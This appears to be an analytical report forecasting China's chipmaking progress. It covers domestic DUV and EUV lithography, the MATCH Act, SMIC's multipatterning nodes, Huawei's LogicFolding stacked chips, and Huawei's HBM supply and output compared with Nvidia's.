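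Chinese factories have been reluctant even to test domestic lithography machines. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold very few since. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. A factory could probably meet this quota with Chinese etching and deposition tools, which already have more than 40% of their markets in China, and keep using ASML's machines for lithography. So the quota probably doesn't guarantee customers for Chinese lithography machines, although Tom's Hardware says it does.

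Another problem with basing a forecast only on ASML's history is that ASML succeeded. Canon and Nikon also worked on EUV but did not succeed, and a forecast that included their experience would have to allow for China taking far longer than ASML did.

China would probably need less time than ASML's history suggests to get from immersion DUV machines to 7 nm chips. Eleven years passed between ASML's 2007 machines and TSMC's first 7 nm chips, but TSMC spent much of that time developing several generations of transistors. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, so it could use a good enough Chinese machine in its existing process. This is a reason to favour the early end of the DUV range, around 2032 or slightly before. The same reasoning doesn't apply to EUV, because no Chinese factory has used it in production.

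### Domestic DUV machines in 2026

The first test of the forecast came within about a month. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has taken over engineering teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

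ASML's shares fell by about 8% that day. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the June forecast, which was "barely a month old". James's article made the opposite mistake. Its headline gave 2038, the last year in the forecast's range, as the date for a viable 7 nm machine.

The July news is consistent with the forecast, which is about large-scale commercial use. Aishengna's first machines are going to factories for testing, and Reuters' source said they were still far from matching ASML's. Aishengna's machines reportedly print features for 28 nm chips in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but the company has not shown one in public or released figures for speed or overlay. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that making a few machines is very different from making ones that work for "high-volume manufacturing".

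The AI Futures Project had thought Yuliangsheng might start selling a machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML took six years to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's first 7 nm chips came nine years after the NXT:1950i. Counting from 2027 gives 2033 to 2036, the same range as in the forecast. If Aishengna's machine is really as good as the NXT:1950i and arrived in 2026, the range becomes 2032 to 2035, about a year earlier.

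Aishengna plans to make far fewer immersion machines than ASML. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). Aishengna's output would be about 4% of ASML's in the first year and 12% in the second. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. Replacing that many at 20 a year would take nine years, even if the Chinese machines worked as fast as the imported ones.

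Aishengna also still depends on Japan for some critical components, although most are Chinese. Supplier delays limited production in 2026. In November SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its own factory machines were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The machines cannot work without the remaining components, which may well be the hardest to make.

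In September, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS were more optimistic. They expected China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They did not say that these machines would make 7 nm chips in volume, so their estimate is compatible with the June forecast. Still, SMIC would surely try to use the machines for 7 nm as soon as it could. If UBS is right, volume production of 7 nm chips on them looks more likely in the early 2030s than the late 2030s.

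The best evidence over the next year will be chipmakers' use of the machines, which the AI Futures Project says matters far more than any announcement. If SMIC uses Aishengna's machines to make chips it sells, and Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027, the June forecast for DUV will look too cautious.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Engineers completed the machine, which fills almost an entire factory floor, in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, and Reuters' sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, mocked the report as a sign of Western anxiety but did not deny that the laboratory exists.

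The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Reuters, in text reposted by SemiWiki, added that this was still years earlier than "the decade that analysts believed" China would need to match the West. But China would not match the West just by making a few working chips with a prototype. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reported that China hoped to begin mass production by 2028. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said in the article that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume production within a decade.

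The government's 2028 target is consistent with the June forecast. The AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen machine with the demonstration tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. ASML had its first full prototype in 2010 and needed another ten years to reach commercial production at 5 nm. If working chips put the Shenzhen project where ASML was in 2010, commercial production might not start until 2038 even if the project meets its target, or until 2040 if working chips arrive in 2030.

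Other forecasts also look less contradictory once the events are clear.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China catches up, if it is 10 to 15 years behind | 2034–2039 |
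| UBS, September 2026 | A viable Chinese alternative to EUV machines | after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | EUV machines in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

The EUV forecast by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) is less bold than it sounds, because "pre-commercial" could describe any of ASML's EUV machines from 2006 to 2019. On a loose reading, the Shenzhen prototype had already met his EUV condition when he made the forecast. His DUV prediction is more demanding, because a fully Chinese machine could not contain any Japanese parts.

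Public forecasting sites have the same difficulty. One question on Metaculus, where volunteers predict future events, is "When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?" The answer depends on when China has a "fully functional" machine. A single prototype might count, so a forecast of 2030 would be compatible with commercial production in 2040. The AI Futures Project finds that answers in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a similar project at an American research institute, also depend on exactly how the questions are worded.

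ASML's statements are hard to use as evidence. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. ASML knows better than anyone how difficult the work is, but it wants to reassure its shareholders. It also wants to keep selling to China, which gives it a reason to warn, as its former chief executive Peter Wennink did, that export controls would push China to develop the technology itself.

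UBS based its estimate on patents for light sources and lasers, and concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before EUV went into mass production. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, the midpoint of the June forecast based on industry history. This gives some support for a late date, although patents cover only part of the machine and are weak evidence of how reliably it would run. The Next Web's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, is misleadingly weak because UBS ruled out a viable alternative for the next ten years, not just until 2030.

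These dates mean Huawei probably can't rely on domestic EUV machines before the late 2030s. For its chips to catch up by 2035, as some have forecast, either China would have to develop EUV much faster than ASML did, or Huawei would have to find a way to build competitive chips without it.

### The MATCH Act

Until Chinese machines are ready, China depends on the ASML machines it already has and on the few it can still buy. SMIC can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML, but some other Chinese factories can import the NXT:1980Di with a Dutch licence. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close that route by banning sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC.

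The bill would also ban servicing of the machines these companies already own, which could do more damage than the ban on sales. Without regular adjustment and spare parts, lithography machines gradually become less accurate and spend more time out of use. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML's installed machines produce every advanced chip that China makes. Chinese factories have been preparing for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, so production would probably decline rather than stop.

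The ban would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and the bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November and insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export. China still provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

In early December it was unclear whether the MATCH Act would pass in 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, and the Dutch trade minister travelled to Washington to lobby against it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But on 8 December a senior House Republican published the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House could vote on the bill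 that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The text includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to approve the defence bill.

If the act becomes law and the allies go along with it, China's chip output would probably fall for several years. The act could also make Chinese lithography machines good enough sooner, because factories that can't keep their ASML machines running would have to use Aishengna's and help improve them. Japan could slow this improvement by refusing to sell the parts that Aishengna still imports.

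## How far chips can improve without EUV machines

If China has no EUV machines of its own until the late 2030s, Huawei has four ways to make faster chips in the meantime. SMIC can use DUV to fit more transistors into each square millimetre, and Huawei can use larger dies, put more dies in each package, or stack dies. Nvidia can do all four too, and it starts with twice the transistor density.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV

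A single immersion DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured center to center. SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, has wires only 32.5 nm apart in its lowest layer, so SMIC has to make them indirectly. It prints lines about 130 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and etches the original lines away. The remaining film forms two thin lines for each printed one, a technique called double patterning. Repeating the process on the new lines, known as quadruple patterning, gives four for each original. Further exposures then cut the lines into the separate pieces that a circuit needs.

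*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares a cut-open N+3 phone chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030, with a cheap phone chip from TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. N+3 was slightly denser, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre to N6's 107.7 million. But N6's lowest wires are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning.

Quadruple patterning takes more steps and more masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and leaves less room for error. The gaps between N+3's lowest wires are about 10 nm wide. ASML's NXT:1980Di, the immersion machine that some Chinese factories can still import, aligns each pattern to within about 2.5 nm, so a normal alignment error can take up a quarter of a gap.

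Each extra step also adds defects, which hurt large dies most. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work and the defect density then rises by a fifth, the phone die's yield falls to 65%. At the same defect densities, the yield of an 800 mm² die falls from 12% to 8%, so the factory loses a third of its good large dies.

Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts. The gap comes partly from Apple's better core designs and partly from TSMC's newer processes.

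TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for its clients, had identified the process six months earlier. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that comes close to 5 nm without EUV. But in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), the company concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would mean low yields on such large dies.

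Taken literally, that conclusion was wrong. Epoch AI thinks SMIC makes the Ascend 950's logic dies on N+3, and expects Huawei to produce about a million of these chips in 2026. But those dies are much smaller than the 910C's, probably because large ones yield badly. TechInsights itself was more hopeful two months later, when *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

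### What SMIC's next nodes could add

| Period | SMIC node | Million transistors per mm² | TSMC node | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N+3 | 113 | N3P | 224 |
| 2028 | N+4 | about 138 | A16 | more than 250 |
| 2029 to about 2031 | N+5 | about 164 | A14 | roughly twice N+5 |

The SMIC figures are Ahmad and Wagner's, and the TSMC figures come from Epoch AI's. The estimates for N+4 and N+5 rest on the size of a standard cell, the small block that designers repeat to build up a logic circuit. Its area is roughly proportional to its height times the distance between transistor gates. N+3's cells are 228 nm high with gates 57 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could reach 198 nm and 54 nm, which gives

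$$113.4 \times \frac{228 \times 57}{198 \times 54} \approx 137.8.$$

To reach N+4, SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. For N+5, it would probably also move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and lining up new features with those on the other side. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible, but they expect N+4 to be harder and take longer than N+3. They see little point in shrinking beyond N+5 without EUV.

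N+4 might not give SMIC more working transistors per wafer at first. On a 400 mm² die, a 20% higher defect density would reduce the number of good dies by 19%, which would cancel the gain in transistor density.

### Larger dies and packages

Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' FP8 speed between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in 2028. N+4 provides only about a fifth more density, so other improvements have to make the chip about 3.3 times faster. If they all came from more silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, or four dies, each as large as one of the two in the 910C. Faster clocks or better circuit designs would reduce the area needed.

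Larger packages fail more often. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work. Each package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, which implies a success rate of about 98% for each part. At that rate, only 64% of packages with twice as many parts would work.

Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. TSMC's largest package had room for 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026, and TSMC plans to increase that to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

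Large dies are also limited because data enters and leaves through their edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so the number of arithmetic units grows faster than the number of connections that carry their data. Huawei hopes to eventually get around this by bonding memory above or below the logic, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die.

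### LogicFolding

Huawei's main hope for the 2030s is stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. He Tingbo, who runs the company's semiconductor business, set out the theory behind it in May 2026. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), she proposes judging progress by how long signals take to travel and be processed, rather than by how small transistors are.

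A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path, and on modern chips much of the delay comes from the wires. The delay of a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length. Designers reduce this delay by adding amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and power. Folding a square circuit into two layers makes it about 29% narrower and shortens its longest wires by about as much. If those wires had no buffers, their delay would halve.

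This works only if signals can cross between the layers almost anywhere. The solder bumps that join the layers of HBM are too big and too far apart for that, so hybrid bonding replaces them with tiny copper pads. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces extremely flat, lines up the pads and fuses them directly. Even a small dust particle can ruin the connection.

Huawei began selling phones with the first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in the autumn of 2026. The chip has more than 50 million hybrid bonds, about 5 million of which carry signals, according to 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). The total is believable because each of the chip's two dies measures 120.65 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), and a die of that size would hold about 54 million bonds if the pads were 1.5 micrometres apart.

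The Kirin 9050 Pro is less radical than the theory. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a chip that the hardware channel Geekerwan had sliced open. The upper die, apparently made on N+3, does most of the computing. The lower die, apparently made on the older N+2, holds the caches (small, fast memories) and the input and output circuits. Each major block spans both dies, so in the fastest core the caches sit directly beneath the circuits that use them. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a second die, though with far fewer connections between the dies. Huawei has shown that it can put cache under logic with very finely spaced connections, but not yet that it can split the arithmetic units of an AI chip between two layers.

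### What Huawei gained from its first folded chip

Huawei reports that transistor density rose 54% over the previous chip, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, and that peak clock speed rose 13%, to 3.1 GHz. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, adds that power fell 41% in the main processor cores, 58% in the graphics unit and 66% in the AI unit. Huawei made these measurements itself, with both chips running at the same performance.

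Most of the saving in the main cores comes from a lower voltage. Shorter wires leave more spare time in each clock cycle, so the chip can do the same work at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so this should save 33%. Cutting what remains by another 12% would bring the total saving to Huawei's figure of 41%.

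However, Huawei has described the result in two incompatible ways. In September it said the cores used 41% less power, but in November it said their efficiency had risen by 41%, which would mean they used only 29% less power. The drop in voltage fits the September claim better.

Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Averaged over both dies, the new chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than the flat chip's 155 million. Huawei therefore needs about 30% more silicon for the same number of transistors. Stacking can make a chip faster, but it also uses more wafers, and SMIC's supply is limited.

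Huawei's density figures are also higher than those given by the industry's usual measure, by which N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei plans to reach 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert these targets to 215 million and 295 million by the usual measure. Two layers of N+3 can hold at most about 227 million, so the 2031 target probably requires a third layer, a much denser process or some use of EUV.

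The gain in phones still looks substantial. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the new chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, according to IT之家. Bernstein also warns that yield and heat remain problems for mass production, and both are worse for AI chips.

### Yield when dies are stacked

A stack works only if all its dies work. If nobody tests them before bonding, two dies of area A both work with probability

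$$e^{-AD} \times e^{-AD} = e^{-2AD},$$

which is also the yield of a single die twice as large. Stacking gets around the maximum die size, but it does not get around defects. The table shows what a factory would get from 100 dies at the defect density assumed earlier, if the bonding never failed.

| Die size | Good dies out of 100 | Share of untested stacks that work | Good stacks without testing | Good stacks with testing first |
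|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70 | 49% | 24 or 25 | 35 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35 | 12% | 6 | 18 |
| 800 mm² | 12 | 1.5% | fewer than 1 | 6 |

Testing helps because the factory can throw away a bad die before it ruins a good one. Testing raises output by less than half for the phone chip but eightfold for the 800 mm² die. Switching off faulty circuits would improve all of these figures.

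Testing only helps this much if the factory can pick out good dies and bond them one at a time. Huawei instead bonds two whole wafers and cuts them up afterwards, so it can't choose which dies are paired. This is tolerable for a phone chip, but for an AI chip with 400 mm² dies, it would produce only 6 working stacks per 100 dies, compared with 18 if good dies were bonded individually.

TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, who says that Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control the machines that bond single dies. Epoch AI lists those machines as uncontrolled:

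| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | none |
| Bonding single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | none |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | limited |
| Etching vertical holes for wiring | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | on Lam Research only |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | yes |
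| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | none |

Sales figures fit Epoch AI's account better. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies, got 45% of its revenue from China at the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. But Besi also sells other packaging equipment, so this does not prove that Chinese factories are buying its hybrid bonders. If they can buy them, Huawei has a way to make large stacks at a reasonable yield.

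China also has some experience with hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC already uses it in flash memory, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Hybrid bonding is easier in flash memory than in logic, because flash runs cooler and tolerates more defects. Design software is another gap, since American sanctions keep Huawei from buying the leading programs and researchers at Peking University have only a prototype of a tool for laying out folded chips.

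### Heat and power

In a chip with two stacked layers, heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape. Epoch AI puts a phone chip's power at perhaps 10 watts, which is about 0.08 watts per square millimetre for the Kirin 9050 Pro. A 910C uses about 700 watts for 1,330 mm² of logic, or about 0.5 watts per square millimetre, although its memory uses some of that power. An AI chip therefore produces around six times as much heat per unit of area, even without stacking. Liquid cooling helps, but two such layers at full speed would double the heat under the same cold plate.

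He Tingbo answered this objection in September, in a paper listed on ChinaXiv, China's preprint site, under *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破*. She argues that most of a chip's energy goes into moving signals, so shorter wires reduce the heat at its source. Huawei's phone results partly support her. With 54% more transistors per unit of area and 41% less power for the same work, heat per unit of area would fall by about 9%. If power fell by only 29%, as Huawei's November statement implies, heat per unit of area would rise by about 9%.

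Both results assume that Huawei uses the lower voltage to save power. But buyers of AI chips want more speed, and a faster clock usually requires raising the voltage again. A folded Ascend would probably have to run slower than its transistors allow, and so lose some of the gain from stacking.

The upper die also has to get its power through the lower one. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the Kirin's lower die, which take up about 8% of its usable area, including the clearance around them. At 0.9 volts, a 10-watt phone chip needs about 11 amperes, while a 700-watt AI chip needs nearly 800. Supplying that much current takes many more connections, which leaves less room for circuits. TrendForce reports that Huawei hopes to free up more than 30% of the space for wiring by ending these connections at a lower layer of metal. Huawei also plans to bond the dies at lower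 temperatures.

Huawei intends to work on these problems in three more generations of phone chips before it folds an Ascend AI chip in 2030. It sells tens of millions of phones, which gives its factories plenty of practice, but they will learn less from phone chips about cooling a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

### Nvidia's stacked chips

When Nvidia's stacked Feynman chip arrives in 2028, Huawei will still be making single-layer AI chips. Its 970, made on the N+4 process, would have about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with more than 500 million for Feynman if both Feynman layers use TSMC's A16 process. The density gap would grow from about twofold in 2026 to nearly fourfold in 2028.

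Folding would mostly return Huawei to its current position relative to the leading edge. Two full layers of N+4 or N+5 would hold between 275 million and 330 million transistors per square millimetre, so Feynman would still be 1.5 to 1.8 times as dense two years after its release. AMD may pass Huawei's 2031 target even sooner. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that its MI450X, which stacks two TSMC dies, reaches a theoretical density of 460 million per square millimetre in 2026.

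Other companies can also use LogicFolding. Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, plans to license Huawei's patents, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). TSMC can make Qualcomm's chips, so Qualcomm could combine Huawei's method with transistors that Huawei cannot get.

Huawei could still gain if stacking becomes the main source of progress for everyone. TSMC's density rises only about 12% between N3P and A16, while Huawei got 54% from its first fold. If TSMC's improvements stay that small, the number of layers might matter more than the process. That would help Huawei because export controls have left China with better access to bonding machines than to lithography machines. Nvidia could also have trouble with Feynman. Epoch AI notes that the chip might use an older process for one of its layers, and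 it could prove harder to make than Nvidia expects.

To match Feynman's density with N+5, Huawei would need just over three layers, so in practice four. If the dies were 400 mm² and weren't tested before bonding, only about 1.5% of the stacks would work. Huawei would have to bond tested dies one at a time, lose very few of them in three rounds of bonding, and remove the heat from the middle layers. Each chip would also use four dies instead of the two in Nvidia's, so Huawei would need twice as much silicon for the same area of stacked logic, even if its yields were as good as TSMC's.

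Huawei might find it easier to improve memory. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip generates text, so an Ascend could generate text much faster, without more transistors for arithmetic, if Huawei can bond memory directly to the chip's logic. Nvidia also has longer-term plans to stack memory on logic, so Huawei would have to do it first or better to gain on Nvidia.

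## How many chips China can make or buy

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei presented its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The request suggests that Huawei expects to have more logic dies than it can pair with memory. US controls cut off its legal supply of foreign HBM at the end of 2024, and Chinese factories have only begun to make their own. Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia chips or rent them abroad, but the US and Chinese governments both restrict that trade.

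### Where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins ordinary memory dies, etches holes through them, fills the holes with copper and stacks eight or more. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, but at the end of 2025 it was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with memory from four sources.

| Memory | Chip | Units | Share of Huawei's computing power |
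|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, probably LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | 44% |
| Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 910C | 430,000 | 38% |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 14% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% |

Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks in the stockpile, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

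Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million memory stacks. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. If a fifth of the packages failed, making those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Using smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025 saved enough stacks for another 150,000. These stacks are too small for the 950DT, so Huawei will probably stop making the 910C when they run out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026.

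Smuggling is the least certain source. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent HBM to China on chips that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues thought this had stopped by September 2025, because the distributors' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI still includes smuggled memory in its 2026 estimate. It treats any revenue above the distributors' usual level as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Rising memory prices would also raise the distributors' revenues, so this method could count legitimate sales as smuggling.

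The estimate for Chinese-made HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 GB of memory, because CXMT probably can't yet mass-produce the taller stacks that the 144 GB version needs. Comparisons with Nvidia that use the 144 GB version therefore overstate how much memory most customers would get.

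### The forecast for 2027 and 2028

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign memory, Epoch AI leaves out the stockpile and smuggling and converts memory wafers into finished chips. The main assumptions are these:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

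XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei. A wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 depend on wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was still making far fewer than 30,000 wafers a month. Allowing for this delay and treating the wafer figures as year-end rates cuts the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

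On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

Huawei's supply of memory improves quickly in this forecast, but the total gap only halves. The gap in computing power is the gap in usable HBM times the gap in computing power per gigabyte:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 197 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 = 99$$

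Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its chips get much faster without needing much more memory. Huawei's output grows about eightfold in those two years, and Nvidia's about fourfold.

The factor of 9 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its 2028 chip, and Nvidia has not announced the amount. Early reports said about 1 TB, but HBM is scarce for everyone, and Epoch AI now assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, the same supply of HBM would make only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead over Huawei would be about 25 times instead of 99. Huawei could also make more chips by putting less memory in each, but it would then need more logic dies.

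Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. In 2026 its chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so Nvidia's total bandwidth is 71 times Huawei's, about the same as the ratio for HBM. By 2028 the bandwidth ratio falls to 32. Huawei's output is then about 3% of Nvidia's measured by bandwidth and 1% measured by arithmetic.

The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too, so it doesn't cover everything Huawei can make with Chinese parts. Adding the 950PR to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, compared with 0.5% for those 950DTs alone. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap of further chips without HBM. But Huawei has since split the 960 into two versions as well, and if the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, Huawei could make many more chips than forecast.

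Huawei is also designing its own HBM. Peddie reports that its researchers will describe a stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as in HBM4, the newest standard, at a conference in February 2027. Each connection can therefore run at half the speed while the stack moves just as much data, which suits a manufacturer that can't make the fastest memory. The design bonds five whole wafers together, which lowers yield, as it does in Huawei's folded phone chips. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would. The design could improve bandwidth, but Huawei would still need CXMT or another company to make the wafers.

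### An optimistic case for 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030, and the share it uses for HBM could rise from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would give it ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some estimates put the capacity of all Chinese memory makers at 1.4 million wafers a month by 2030.

Epoch AI tests a higher figure, 2 million wafers a month with 30% used for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the capacity of CXMT and XMC at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At 1.4 million wafers a month, the same method gives about 8 to 13 million.

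Those figures are much larger than any earlier year's, but they are only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If Nvidia kept growing at the same pace until 2030, Huawei's figures would be 3% to 4% of Nvidia's. The calculation also relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, which has no published memory size, so it is a rough estimate of what is possible, not a prediction.

Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers gave it, its output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in the 80,000 chips that smuggling supports in 2026 would cost about $115 million, before allowing for failed packages. Smuggling hundreds of times more memory would be very hard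 to hide.

### SMIC has wafers to spare

For now, Huawei can get more logic dies than it can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. Huawei had also used a front company to evade export controls and obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

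A rough calculation supports the view that SMIC's capacity is not what limits AI chip production. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies. If 35% of them work, a wafer yields about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would need about 43,000 wafers, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year. The true share is probably higher, because some of that capacity can't run SMIC's newest process and some packages fail. Huawei's phones also need many of the same wafers, and its folded phone chip uses two dies instead of one.

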